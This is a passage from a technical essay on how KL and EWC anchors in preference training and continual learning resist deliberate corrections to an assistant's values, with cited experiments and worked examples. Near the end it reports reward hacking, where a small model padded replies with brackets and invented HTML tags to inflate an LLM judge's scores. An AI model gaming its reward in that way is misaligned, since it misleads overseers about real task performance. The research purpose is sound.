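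Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied the anchor's strength in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, which gives more direct evidence that the anchor is partly responsible. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, and measured the results on held-out pairs. The last column is the score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares the model's replies with GPT-4's own.

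| β | Pairs where the model beats the reference's margin | Pairs in the right order | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | – | 43.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.1 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4 |

The second column, which is what DPO trains for, hardly changes as the anchor weakens, but the third rises by 21 points. So at β = 0.1 the model had moved towards the better reply in most pairs, but in many of them it had not moved far enough to change its preference.

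Weakening the anchor to β = 0.005 made the Mistral model's replies worse and caused a second model, Tulu 2, to break down completely. Smaller values of β also produced more extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens, the pieces of text that a model predicts one at a time. The token that ends a reply lost the most probability, a collateral change that made the models more long-winded.

### Ignoring the reference only where it opposes the data

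Yuan and colleagues call the fading signal "premature satisfaction". They call a pair pessimistic if the reference policy prefers the rejected reply, and their remedy changes only those pairs.

Choosing a better reference policy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A test on UltraFeedback compared three references built from Llama 3 8B. Stronger references were pessimistic less often, but even the strongest, which had already been through preference training, preferred the wrong reply in about 45% of pairs. Correcting a value is harder still, because a reference policy that holds the old value is pessimistic on nearly every relevant pair.

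Their method, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, replaces Δ_ref in the loss with zero whenever it is negative. This changes nothing where the reference policy agrees with the data, but where it disagrees, the loss treats the reference as neutral, so the weight depends only on the model's own preference between the two replies. For the paramedic pair, the weight at the flip becomes one half at any β, compared with 0.03 for ordinary DPO at β = 0.5.

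In the cleanest comparison, DPO and HyPO started from the same Llama 3 model with the same reference policy and settings. HyPO put 60.4% of held-out pairs in the right order, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and scored 28.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 24.3. Adding ordinary supervised training on the chosen replies to DPO raised its results only to 56.3% and 26.1. Yuan and colleagues also report an average improvement of 41.2% over DPO across their benchmarks, but that version of HyPO also used a better reference policy and required the chosen reply to win by an extra margin, so the figure overstates the effect of changing Δ_ref alone.

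HyPO's gain of 4.5 points in correct rankings is modest for a method that removes the offset from every pessimistic pair. One likely reason is that the comparison used β = 0.01. With an anchor that weak, a gap of 6.9 nats still leaves a weight of 0.48 at the flip, so there was little premature satisfaction to correct except on pairs with very large gaps. HyPO might help more with the stronger anchors that developers would use for protection, but this experiment did not test them.

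HyPO also gives up protection against bad labels, because it lifts the anchor wherever the data contradict it, whether or not the overseers meant them to. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if the reference policy is right and the label is wrong, their method pushes hard in the wrong direction. Suppose the assistant used to tell a user's employer about an illness in 0.1% of cases, and 60% of raters mistakenly favour telling. At β = 0.5, perfect training with DPO would raise that rate to 0.2%, while HyPO would raise it to about 25%.

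Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, keeps the offset but adds a penalty that applies only while the model still prefers the rejected reply. The penalty lowers the probability of the reference policy's most likely answer, which for the assistant would be the refusal. This raised AlpacaEval 2 scores from 41.8 to 46.4 on a Llama 3 model and from 66.9 to 78.2 on a Gemma 2 model. Sun does not report how many rankings flipped, and leaves tests of safety and factual accuracy to future work. Another approach, TR-DPO, shrinks the offset itself by updating the reference policy during training.

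### Preference training moved expressed values very little on ordinary data

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured what models say, which is closer to what people usually mean by a value than how models rank fixed replies. They compiled 550 questions on 11 contested topics such as immigration and the death penalty, sampled five answers to each question at many points during training, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They defined a model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each of the three stances.

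They track two quantities. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's probability between the start and end of a training phase. Drift time is the fraction of the phase that passes before the stance gets close to its highest or lowest point, where "close" means within the 95% confidence interval. (They use "drift" for any such change, including one that the trainers want.)

Supervised training on written answers caused most of the change in stances. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9% of the phase. They then continued with three kinds of preference training: PPO, which has an explicit KL penalty; DPO; and SimPO, which has no reference policy. With UltraFeedback as the preference data, most stances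 moved by less than 0.2. They call this minimal, which is fair for DPO, where no change exceeded 0.13 on the three topics they tabulate, but less so for SimPO, which raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

The training data largely explain why the shifts were small. In UltraFeedback and the Anthropic dataset, the chosen and rejected replies usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style. Training on such pairs cannot teach a model a new value, whatever the setting of β.

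So Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that do contrast. For 9,453 prompts, a large model wrote one reply supporting a position and one opposing it, and the researchers trained with either the supporting or the opposing replies marked as chosen. These are the changes in the chosen stance for the Llama model that had trained on WildChat:

| Topic and chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
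| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action, support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO's KL penalty keeps the model near its starting values, and that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards but only partly instils ones it doesn't. The first conclusion fits these results, but the second fits less well, since on abortion and climate DPO moved the model further towards opposition than towards support. A rise of 0.90 means that opposition to abortion went from at most 10% of answers to at least 90%, a nearly complete flip, and DPO produced it with an anchor of β = 0.1.

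PPO's stability may not be general either. When the same Llama model had instead learned from Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, PPO raised opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54, more than DPO's 0.31. But the paper reports exactly the same magnitudes for a Qwen model, so at least one set of results must be a mistake, and neither is safe to rely on.

### SimPO also moved little, and it has no anchor

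SimPO trains a model to give the chosen reply a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a fixed margin γ. Its loss does not include the reference policy. If SimPO still barely changes a model's values, that might seem to show that the anchor is not the only reason preference training falls short.

The SimPO results in *Value Drifts* are weak evidence for that inference because the methods used different learning rates. Bhatia and colleagues trained DPO at 0.00001 but SimPO and PPO at 0.0000005, which is twenty times smaller. They reasonably followed the settings recommended for each method, but SimPO may have shifted values less simply because each step was smaller. The smaller learning rate could also partly explain PPO's small shifts, which seem to come from the KL penalty.

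They attribute SimPO's limited shifts to its signal fading once the chosen reply leads by the margin γ. If that were the main limit, raising γ should have produced larger shifts, but the shifts stayed much the same across the range of values they tried. They take this as a sign that the limit is built into the method. I think it is at least as natural to read it as a sign that training rarely reached the margin.

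In a better test, Liu and colleagues compared DPO with an otherwise identical loss that left out the reference policy, using the same Mistral model and data and the best β for each. Without the reference, the model ranked 69.7% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 60.5% for DPO. The anchor therefore accounts for some of the wrong rankings, but about 30% of pairs stayed wrong without it. The most likely causes of the remaining errors are doubtful labels and a failure to generalise to new pairs. The model trained without a reference also wrote replies about twice as long as DPO's and scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 (12.8 against 16.3).

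## How a quadratic weight penalty sets the price of a change

A quadratic penalty can be small or large for the same change in behaviour, depending on which weights produce the change and how strongly the anchor penalizes moving them.

### Where a single weight settles

Take a network with one weight. Put its anchor point at 0 and the value that best fits the corrective data at 1. Near its minimum a smooth loss is roughly a parabola, so the trainer minimises

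(h/2)(θ − 1)² + (λF/2)θ²

The curvature h measures how sharply the corrective loss rises as the weight moves away from its new target, and λF is the stiffness of the anchor. The slope of the sum is h(θ − 1) + λFθ, which is zero at

θ = h / (h + λF)

The weight stops at a fraction h/(h + λF) of the way to its target. It stops halfway if λF equals h, and a tenth of the way if λF is nine times h.

A trainer could compensate by aiming past the intended value. When λF equals h, for example, data that favour a value of 2 would bring a weight anchored at 0 to 1. But this requires a good estimate of λF, and any weight that the anchor holds less firmly than expected will overshoot.

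### How long the change takes

In small steps, gradient descent moves the weight at a speed of h − (h + λF)θ, where time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Starting from 0, the weight follows

θ(t) = h/(h + λF) × (1 − e^(−(h + λF)t))

Setting this equal to a fraction s and solving for t gives the time to cover that fraction of the distance:

t = −ln( 1 − s(h + λF)/h ) / (h + λF)

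The table uses h = 1 and s = 0.5. Its third column applies the settling point to the paramedic example, assuming that the log-odds of disclosure rise in proportion to the weight and that the corrective data favour a disclosure rate of exactly 90%.

| λF | Where the weight settles | Disclosure rate there | Time to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 30% | 0.92 |
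| 0.9 | 0.53 | 11% | 1.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 9% | 2.66 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 9% | never |

At a learning rate of 0.01, these times range from 69 to 266 steps. Raising the stiffness from 0.99 to 1 turns a slow correction into an impossible one, because the weight then approaches the halfway mark but never reaches it.

As with a KL penalty, the anchor does not affect the initial speed, which here is h. An anchored weight reaches its stopping point sooner than a free one. With λF = 1, it covers 90% of the distance available to it in 1.15 units of time, compared with 2.30 for a free weight. A training curve that flattens early may therefore be a sign of a stiff anchor, though a trainer could easily mistake it for a finished correction.

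Stiffness can also slow training indirectly. Aryal (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?*, notes that gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate is too large for the stiffest weight. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the usual momentum of 0.9, λF can be at most about 380. Lowering the learning rate to keep training stable slows every weight, including those the anchor barely holds. Aryal avoids this by applying the penalty separately after each ordinary step, using an exact update that moves the weights part of the way back to the anchor point.

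### How much corrective data it takes

The curvature h comes from the corrective examples. If the loss adds up over n examples and each one contributes curvature c, then h = nc, and the weight can pass a fraction s of the distance only if

n > (λF/c) × s/(1 − s)

The number of examples needed is proportional to λF. It also grows steeply with s. Covering 90% of the distance takes nine times as many examples as covering half, and covering 99% takes 99 times as many.

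Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived EWC from Bayes' rule, which offers a way to interpret this ratio. What the network learned from the old data becomes its prior for the new task, and the penalty approximates the logarithm of that prior. If F is an average over old examples, λ is the number of old examples the anchor represents. If the anchor represents 10,000 old conversations, training on 10,000 equally informative corrective examples would move the weight halfway from its old value to the value those examples favor.

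In a correction, the overseers have already decided that the old examples were wrong about emergencies. The old examples are therefore worse evidence than the new ones about what the assistant should do, so a compromise between the two isn't sensible.

Most training code averages the loss over examples instead of summing it. Adding corrective examples then makes the estimate of the target more accurate but leaves h unchanged, so the trainer has to multiply the corrective loss by a larger factor or reduce λ.

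### With many weights, the softest ones set the price

A real network can usually produce the same behaviour by moving different weights. Suppose the log-odds of disclosure are the sum of two weights, one with importance F₁ = 1 and the other with F₂ = 0.01. The cheapest way to raise the sum puts 99% of the movement on the second weight, and the combined stiffness is

λ / (1/F₁ + 1/F₂)

This comes to λ/101, about a hundredth of the stiffness of the first weight alone. A correction incurs little penalty if at least one weight that affects the behaviour matters little for anything else. Kirkpatrick and colleagues relied on this when they designed EWC. A large network has many settings of its weights that perform equally well, so a good solution to the new task probably exists close to the solution for the old one.

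The correction incurs a large penalty when every weight that affects disclosure to paramedics also matters for something the anchor protects. Trainers often merge the penalties for several old tasks into one, and after that λF no longer shows which task made a weight hard to change.

### What the quadratic picture leaves out

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania et al., 2018) showed that the EWC penalty approximates the KL divergence between the old network and the new one for very small changes. The paramedic correction is too large for this approximation, because it shifts the log-odds of disclosure on emergency prompts by 9.1. The Fisher information for those log-odds is p(1 − p), or about 0.001, so the quadratic formula estimates the divergence as ½ × 0.001 × 9.1², or 0.04. The actual divergence is 2.3 for forward KL and 5.9 for reverse KL.

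The formula is so far off because it extrapolates from a point where the assistant almost always refuses, so a small change in the log-odds hardly affects its behaviour. If the trainer computed F from emergency prompts alone, EWC would barely resist the correction. In practice, most of the resistance probably comes from other behaviours that use the same weights.

The curvature of the corrective loss also changes. For written demonstrations it is again p(1 − p), which rises from 0.001 at the start to 0.25 at a disclosure rate of one half, then falls to 0.09 at the target. The time formula is therefore useful for estimating how training time depends on λF, but it predicts the number of steps poorly.

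EWC also gives each weight its own importance and ignores how weights combine. If the effects of two weights cancel out, moving them together does no harm, but the penalty is the same as if the effects had added up. The penalty can also be too small. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to play Breakout, then added noise only in directions that, by their estimate, had no effect on its output. The score should have stayed the same, but it fell as much as it did under noise spread across the weights in inverse proportion to their importance. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

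Finally, the trainer computes F once, as an average over old inputs. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, points out that an average can hide weights that matter only for a small subset of inputs, and that it goes out of date as the network's weights change. For example, if medical emergencies make up one in a thousand old conversations, a weight that matters only in emergencies gets a thousandth of the importance it would get from emergencies alone.

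### Intransigence

Chaudhry and colleagues used the term intransigence for a network's inability to learn something new. They measured it on the newest task, as the accuracy of a reference model trained on all the data at once minus the accuracy of the network that learned the tasks in sequence. Forgetting is the best accuracy a network had on an old task minus its current accuracy on that task.

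A single weight moves h/(h + λF) of the way to its target and falls short by the remaining λF/(h + λF), so reducing one always increases the other. A network with many weights can reduce both by moving the weights that matter little.

Their 2018 experiments used small networks, but they separate two causes of intransigence that are easy to confuse. A network learned handwritten digits two at a time and then had to tell all ten apart. The comparison used a faster version of EWC that they had developed:

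| Training | Forgetting | Intransigence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 0.62 | 0.29 | 38.0% |
| EWC | 0.08 | 0.77 | 55.8% |
| EWC with ten stored examples of each old digit | 0.14 | 0.22 | 79.7% |

The anchor nearly stopped the forgetting, but the network then scored 77 percentage points below the reference on the last pair of digits. However, the last row uses the same λ as the row above it. Much of the intransigence arose because the network was never trained on old and new digits together, so it couldn't tell them apart. When the network was given the correct pair of digits to choose from at test time, EWC's intransigence was only 0.01.

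The same may be true of the paramedic correction. If the corrective data contain only emergencies, the assistant has little chance to learn what distinguishes a paramedic from an employer. Adding some ordinary conversations in which it should still refuse might help more than weakening the anchor.

### Penalty strength on models with 9 billion parameters

In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether a well-chosen λ can avoid both problems in a language model. They trained Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes judging stances in Chinese, completing code, answering science questions and simplifying German text. Each task had 5,000 training examples. They tried EWC at λ = 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and compared it with their own method, which protects features instead of weights.

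Plasticity below is the average score on each task immediately after the model learned it. Retention is the average share of that score left at the end of the sequence.

| Method | Plasticity | Retention | Final average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 0.564 | 69% | 0.379 |
| EWC, λ = 100 | 0.584 | 90% | 0.524 |
| EWC, λ = 10,000 | 0.412 | 99% | – |
| Feature protection, no stored data | 0.580 | 93% | 0.539 |
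| Feature protection, with stored data | 0.570 | 97% | 0.559 |

At λ = 100, which gave the best results on validation data, EWC did not impair learning, but the model still lost about 10% of its earlier scores. At λ = 10,000, the model kept almost all of its earlier scores but learned new tasks much less well. This last result comes from a single run, and the others are averages over three.

Ning and colleagues conclude that tuning λ cannot resolve this trade-off. Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the values they tried were a factor of ten apart and the best compromise could lie between them. The trade-off was also milder in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, where EWC raised retention from 92% to 97% and lowered plasticity from 0.607 to 0.578, a loss of about 5%.

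Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable verdict in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*. They applied EWC to an image classifier at strengths from 10 to 10¹⁰ and found that one value, 10⁷, worked well on four datasets. The gain was largest on a collection of artistic renderings of objects, where retention rose from 79% to 96%. Plasticity, measured against a model trained on each task alone, fell from 99.6% to 93.2%.

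The two groups also applied the anchor to different quantities. Both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. Zheng and colleagues computed importance for the product, while Ning and colleagues stored an importance score for each entry of the thin matrices. When Zheng and colleagues tried the second method, plasticity on one dataset was 96.5% instead of 98.0%, and retention was almost the same. That difference is far too small to explain a drop from 0.584 to 0.412.

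Neither study tested a correction. Their new tasks don't contradict the old ones, so a network can in principle do well on both. The paramedic correction requires the assistant to do the opposite of what it learned, on prompts like those it learned from, so I expect intransigence to be worse.

### Protecting one task's weights also constrains unrelated features

Ning and colleagues attribute the trade-off partly to how networks store concepts. A single neuron usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so an anchor that limits changes to its weights to protect one concept also makes the others harder to change.

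They tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. A feature is more likely than a neuron to respond to one recognisable concept. The dictionary had 16,384 features at each of three layers of Gemma, and the median neuron's output involved between 500 and 1,350 of them, depending on the layer.

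For each pair of tasks, they took the 5% of neurons with the highest Fisher importance for task A. The outputs of these neurons span a region of the model's internal space, which the anchor in effect protects. A feature's exposure is the fraction of its direction that lies in this region. They then divided the exposure of task B's features, which is collateral, by that of task A's features, which is intended. A ratio of 1 would mean that the anchor constrains both tasks' features equally.

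| Tasks | Weight protection | Feature protection |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE (varied) | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| MedCL (ten biomedical tasks) | 0.96 | 0.61 |

A related test used a simple classifier to predict which of two tasks an important neuron or feature belonged to. The classifier did no better than chance when given a neuron's output direction, but when given a feature's direction, it ranked a random pair correctly about 87% of the time.

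For the paramedic correction, a ratio of 0.91 to 0.96 suggests that weights protected to preserve, say, financial privacy would resist a change to the health rule almost as much as a change to financial privacy itself. The size of the gap between the two methods is less certain. The test measures both methods against the autoencoder's own features, which favours feature protection because task A's features lie within the region they span. It also measures only the directions in which neurons write their output, while the anchor holds their input weights too.

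Their alternative to EWC applies the anchor to features. Before each task, they run the new training data through the original model and give every feature a score m between 0 and 1 for how much the task uses it. Each feature also passes part of its score to the ten features most similar to it. During training, they track how far each feature has moved on average from its value in the original model, and they add two penalties:

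(1 − m) × max(0, movement − budget)²

max(0, floor × m − movement)²

The first penalty applies when features that the task doesn't use move beyond a small budget. The second applies when features that the task does use move too little. Ning and colleagues show that EWC is the special case with weights in place of features, Fisher information in place of 1 − m, a budget of zero and no second penalty. One variant stores the model's internal states for 200 training sequences from each old task and holds every feature near its stored value on those sequences.

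The version without stored data needs 197 kilobytes per task, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for EWC. It had a higher average final score than EWC in all three comparisons, but its lead on Gemma and TRACE was 0.015, about the size of the variation between runs. The version with stored data did better, and on the biomedical tasks it scored 0.620 against 0.477 for EWC.

This method would suit some corrections better than others. Data about emergencies would activate the features for medication and illness, which the assistant also needs in order to keep a diagnosis from an employer. Without stored data, the method would leave those features free to change for both purposes.

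### Errors in the importance weights

A trainer has to set λ high enough to protect the behaviours that matter. If the estimated importance of one of them is a hundred times too low, λ has to be a hundred times larger to protect it, and the penalty for changing any accurately estimated weight becomes a hundred times stronger than necessary. Errors in F can therefore make a correction difficult even when the estimates for the weights it has to change are accurate.

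Liu and Chang (2026) describe one such error, which they call gradient vanishing, in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*. Importance depends on the squared slope of the loss, and in a classifier's last layer that slope is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the right answer. When the network is confident and correct, both the gap and the importance are close to zero. Chaudhry and colleagues noted in 2018 that Fisher information nearly disappears at a minimum of the loss.

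The error is much larger with the empirical Fisher, a common shortcut that uses the answers recorded in the data instead of answers sampled from the model. If the network gives the recorded answer a probability of 1 − ε, the importance of its weights is proportional to ε² under the shortcut and to roughly ε under the exact calculation. This is probably one reason Zheng and colleagues got their best results with λ = 10⁷ for the empirical Fisher but only 10⁵ for the exact one.

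Liu and Chang propose reversing the sign of the network's raw scores, called logits, while computing importance. A confident right answer then looks like a confident mistake and receives a large importance. This has a large effect on the paramedic correction. Suppose one weight affects only disclosure in emergencies and raises its log-odds one for one, and the trainer uses demonstrations of disclosure. The final rate reaches 90% only if λF × 9.1 is at most 0.1.

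| How the trainer computes F | F | Largest λ that allows 90% disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled from the old model | 0.001 | 11 |
| Answers recorded in the data | 0.000001 | 11,000 |
| Recorded answers, logits reversed | 0.998 | 0.011 |

Gradient vanishing reduces the penalty on this correction because the mistaken refusal is a confident behaviour. A better estimate of importance protects confident mistakes along with everything else, but it also lets the trainer use a smaller λ, which reduces the penalty on corrections that change other weights.

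Wiest traces the same fault to a more general cause. The empirical Fisher weights each old example by the squared size of its loss gradient, so examples that the network gets wrong, some of which are mislabelled, count far more than those it fits well. In a test with a small network and 5% of the labels flipped, the flipped examples accounted for 78% of the total importance. At any given λ, the anchor was on average 4.6 times as stiff as the correctly labelled examples alone would have made it, and most of that stiffness preserved the network's responses to mislabelled examples.

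Dividing each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the output reduced the flipped examples' share to 5.4%. On held-out data, this change raised accuracy on an image benchmark by 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07) and made little difference on three TRACE tasks. Wiest also tested logit reversal, which scored 56.9% on the same image benchmark, against 59.8% for plain EWC, but did much better than plain EWC on a test of labelling regions within images.

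Importance estimates can also be too high. Liu and Chang found what they call redundant protection in Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), a relative of EWC that measures how much each weight affects the size of the network's raw scores. A large negative score for a wrong answer changes a lot when its weights change, so MAS gives those weights a high importance. But the answer's probability is almost zero either way, so the protection achieves nothing. In the two-weight example above, wrongly raising the second weight's importance from 0.01 to 1 would make the correction about fifty times as stiff, because moving that weight would no longer be a way to make the change with little penalty.

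Even an unbiased method gives noisy estimates when it uses few examples. Aryal trained a small network on twenty versions of the scrambled-digit task and varied the number of examples used to compute F. Final accuracy was 61.7% with 10 examples per task and 83.2% with 1,000. Aryal then tried shrinkage, a standard remedy for noisy estimates, by moving each importance weight a quarter of the way to the mean of its group. This raised accuracy by 19.6 points with 10 examples and by 6.2 with 50, made almost no difference with 200, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points with 1,000.

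Shrinkage makes a weight less likely to look unimportant by chance, but it also stiffens weights that really are unimportant, which are the ones a correction has to move. In the two-weight example, shrinking by a quarter raises the smaller importance from 0.01 to 0.13 and makes the correction about twelve times as stiff. In a preliminary comparison on a set of everyday images, where forgetting was small to begin with, Aryal found that shrinkage lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points, mainly because the networks learned new tasks less well. None of those differences was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. For someone planning a correction, computing F from more examples is safer, since it reduces the noise without stiffening the weights that are free to move.

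## Removing the anchor: what becomes cheaper and what is lost

A developer who controls the training procedure can avoid all of these penalties by setting β or λ to zero. The training signal then determines how far the correction goes, but nothing in the objective keeps the assistant's other values from changing.

### What changes when the coefficient is zero

With β at zero, the log-odds of disclosing to the paramedic keep rising, so even a tiny reward gap eventually takes the disclosure rate close to 100%. Setting λ to zero likewise lets a weight reach the value that fits the corrective data. Neither change fixes the slow start of reinforcement learning.

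*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for any β above zero, the best policy under the KL penalty still makes some mistakes if the reference policy made any. This is because the slope of the penalty grows without limit as the probability of a correct reply approaches 1. The mistakes can be very rare. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.05, the assistant would refuse about two paramedics in a million under reverse KL, but about one in twenty under forward KL. A developer who uses reverse KL will therefore rarely need to set β to zero.

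However, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an objective with β at zero makes no reference to the original model, which makes catastrophic forgetting possible. How much protection is lost depends on the anchor. A KL penalty acts only on the prompts in the training run, so it never directly protected values that those prompts don't touch. In EWC, setting λ to zero leaves everything the network has learned unprotected.

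Removing the anchor also removes the limit on how common a wrongly rewarded behaviour can become. If the scoring procedure mistakenly gives a reward of 0.3 for telling an employer about a user's illness, the rate of these reports to employers now rises towards 100%, just as the rate of the wanted disclosure does.

### Weakening the anchor, or lifting it for a while

Weakening the anchor is often enough. At β = 0.1, the paramedic correction reaches its target and the employer mistake stays at 2%. The trainer can also lower β gradually. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried this on a Reddit summarisation task in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), dividing β by two, then three, and so on. This schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resetting the reference policy.

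If the trainer removes the penalty only for the correction, the result depends heavily on when training stops. In the two-behaviour model, with small steps and no penalty, the employer mistake has risen only from 0.1% to 0.14% by the time paramedic disclosure reaches 90%. It rises more slowly at first because its reward is smaller. If training runs 3.3 times as long, the employer mistake reaches 90% too.

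This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the two behaviours use separate weights, which they almost certainly don't, and that someone is measuring the disclosure rate and stops training in time. A mistake that earns the full reward would grow as fast as the correction.

Switching the old anchor back on can quickly undo the correction. The penalty's pull on the log-odds grows with their distance from the reference policy, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also derives, so it pulls strongly on a corrected assistant from the first step. Suppose the trainer restores the anchor at β = 0.1 and continues with data that include emergencies but no longer reward disclosure. In the two-behaviour model, the disclosure rate drops below 50% in under 2% of the steps that reinforcement learning needed to raise it to 90%. The relapse is fast from the start because it begins at a disclosure rate where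 the model changes quickly.

The trainer therefore has to give the assistant a new anchor point, or keep rewarding disclosure with β low enough to allow the target behavior. Leaving the anchor off permanently avoids the relapse but exposes the assistant to drift in every later training run. A system that learns throughout its deployment would remain exposed for as long as it is deployed.

### Removal is safer when the reward is exact

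Ackermann and colleagues ran the most direct test of training without the penalty. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They scored the replies in two ways, with a rule that checked the final answer and with a language-model judge that saw the correct answer and rated the reply's correctness from 1 to 5. In both cases the model also earned points for using the right format. The judge had 1.5 billion parameters, the same as the larger of the two models it scored.

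| Test accuracy | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, removing the penalty made no real difference to the larger model and improved the smaller one by eight points. With the judge, removing it left the larger model far worse than before training. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Ackermann and colleagues describe an example in which the smaller model started filling its replies with brackets and made-up HTML tags. The judge's ratings rose sharply, while real accuracy peaked early.

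The drop to 1.9% comes from a single run, so it shows how badly unpenalised training can go but gives little evidence of how often that happens. For the smaller model, with three runs per setting, the penalty improved accuracy under the judge by only 3.5 points, about as much as accuracy varied between the unpenalised runs. Ackermann and colleagues also used a conservative β without tuning it for these tests.

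Ackermann and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern with reward models, which learn to predict preferences from pairs of replies. They measured how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred a model's reply to a reference reply. Without a KL penalty, the rate stayed at 12.8% for a 0.5B model, rose slightly from 20.6% to 21.7% for a 1.5B model, and rose from 26.3% to 44.2% for a 3B model. With the penalty, the three models reached 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. These comparisons probably make unpenalised training look better than it is, because they used early stopping, which ends a run before hacking has had its full effect.

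Even a rule that scores each answer correctly can leave out something that matters. On a harder set of mathematics problems, unpenalised training raised accuracy on the most difficult types of question from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps. By step 1,000 it had fallen to 14.3%, although accuracy on the easiest types was still rising slowly. The rule didn't require progress on both easy and hard questions.

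Removing the anchor is therefore safer the more exactly the training signal matches what the overseers want. A program could check whether the assistant named the right drug in a scripted emergency. Deciding whether a caller is a paramedic, or whether a reply revealed more than the treatment required, would probably take a judge, and a judge can be fooled. Even a perfect reward for emergencies wouldn't cover how the assistant handles the user's financial records.

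The last row of the table shows gradient regularization, an alternative that Ackermann and colleagues propose. It penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient, which steers training towards regions where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. They argue that hacks tend to occur at narrow peaks in the reward, and in their judge experiment the gradient did grow as hacking began. The method had the best accuracy in all four columns and beat the KL penalty in all three reward-model tests.

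Gradient regularization is not a soft anchor, because it doesn't compare the model with an earlier version. At a point where training without the penalty would settle, the gradient is zero, so the penalty is also zero and doesn't pull the model back towards refusing paramedics. For the same reason, it doesn't directly protect values that don't affect the reward. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that it may favour errors that are broad and flat. Consistently treating employers as paramedics might be one such error by a judge.

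*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also does without an explicit KL penalty, and instead adds a bonus to the reward to guard against errors in the reward model. Its best version peaked at 1.43 on a more trusted reward model that wasn't used in training, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, a standard method that compares several replies to the same prompt, and 1.20 for PPO. Repairing the reward is better suited to correcting a value than keeping the whole model close to its starting point, provided the developer has some idea where the reward is likely to be wrong.

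### Why many recent recipes drop the KL term

Training without a KL penalty became common in 2025, as developers tried to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of those attempts, lists six projects that left out the penalty. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, found that it wasn't essential at large scale and that it kept replies from growing longer. Another, Skywork-OR1, found that the penalty kept the model so close to its reference policy that its scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. Two other projects kept the penalty and also reported large gains.

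Later reports give similar reasons. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, calls omitting the term common practice. It does so to allow less restricted updates, and reports no over-optimisation or instability as a result. *TACLer* (2026), a method for making reasoning more efficient, also drops the term to give the model more freedom. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, drops it instead because the model and its reference policy did not both fit in the memory of the two GPUs available. GLM-5 and Kimi K3, which Lambert names, also omit the term.

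*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses KL divergence to help spread a change instead of resisting it. It trains separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to match them by minimising its reverse KL divergence from the experts. This pulls the single model towards the experts' newly trained behaviour.

These recipes are weak evidence that removing the anchor is safe when correcting a value, because most of the reported successes come from mathematics, code and similar tasks, where a program can check the answer. Ackermann and colleagues make the same distinction, and warn that training without the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or a judge.

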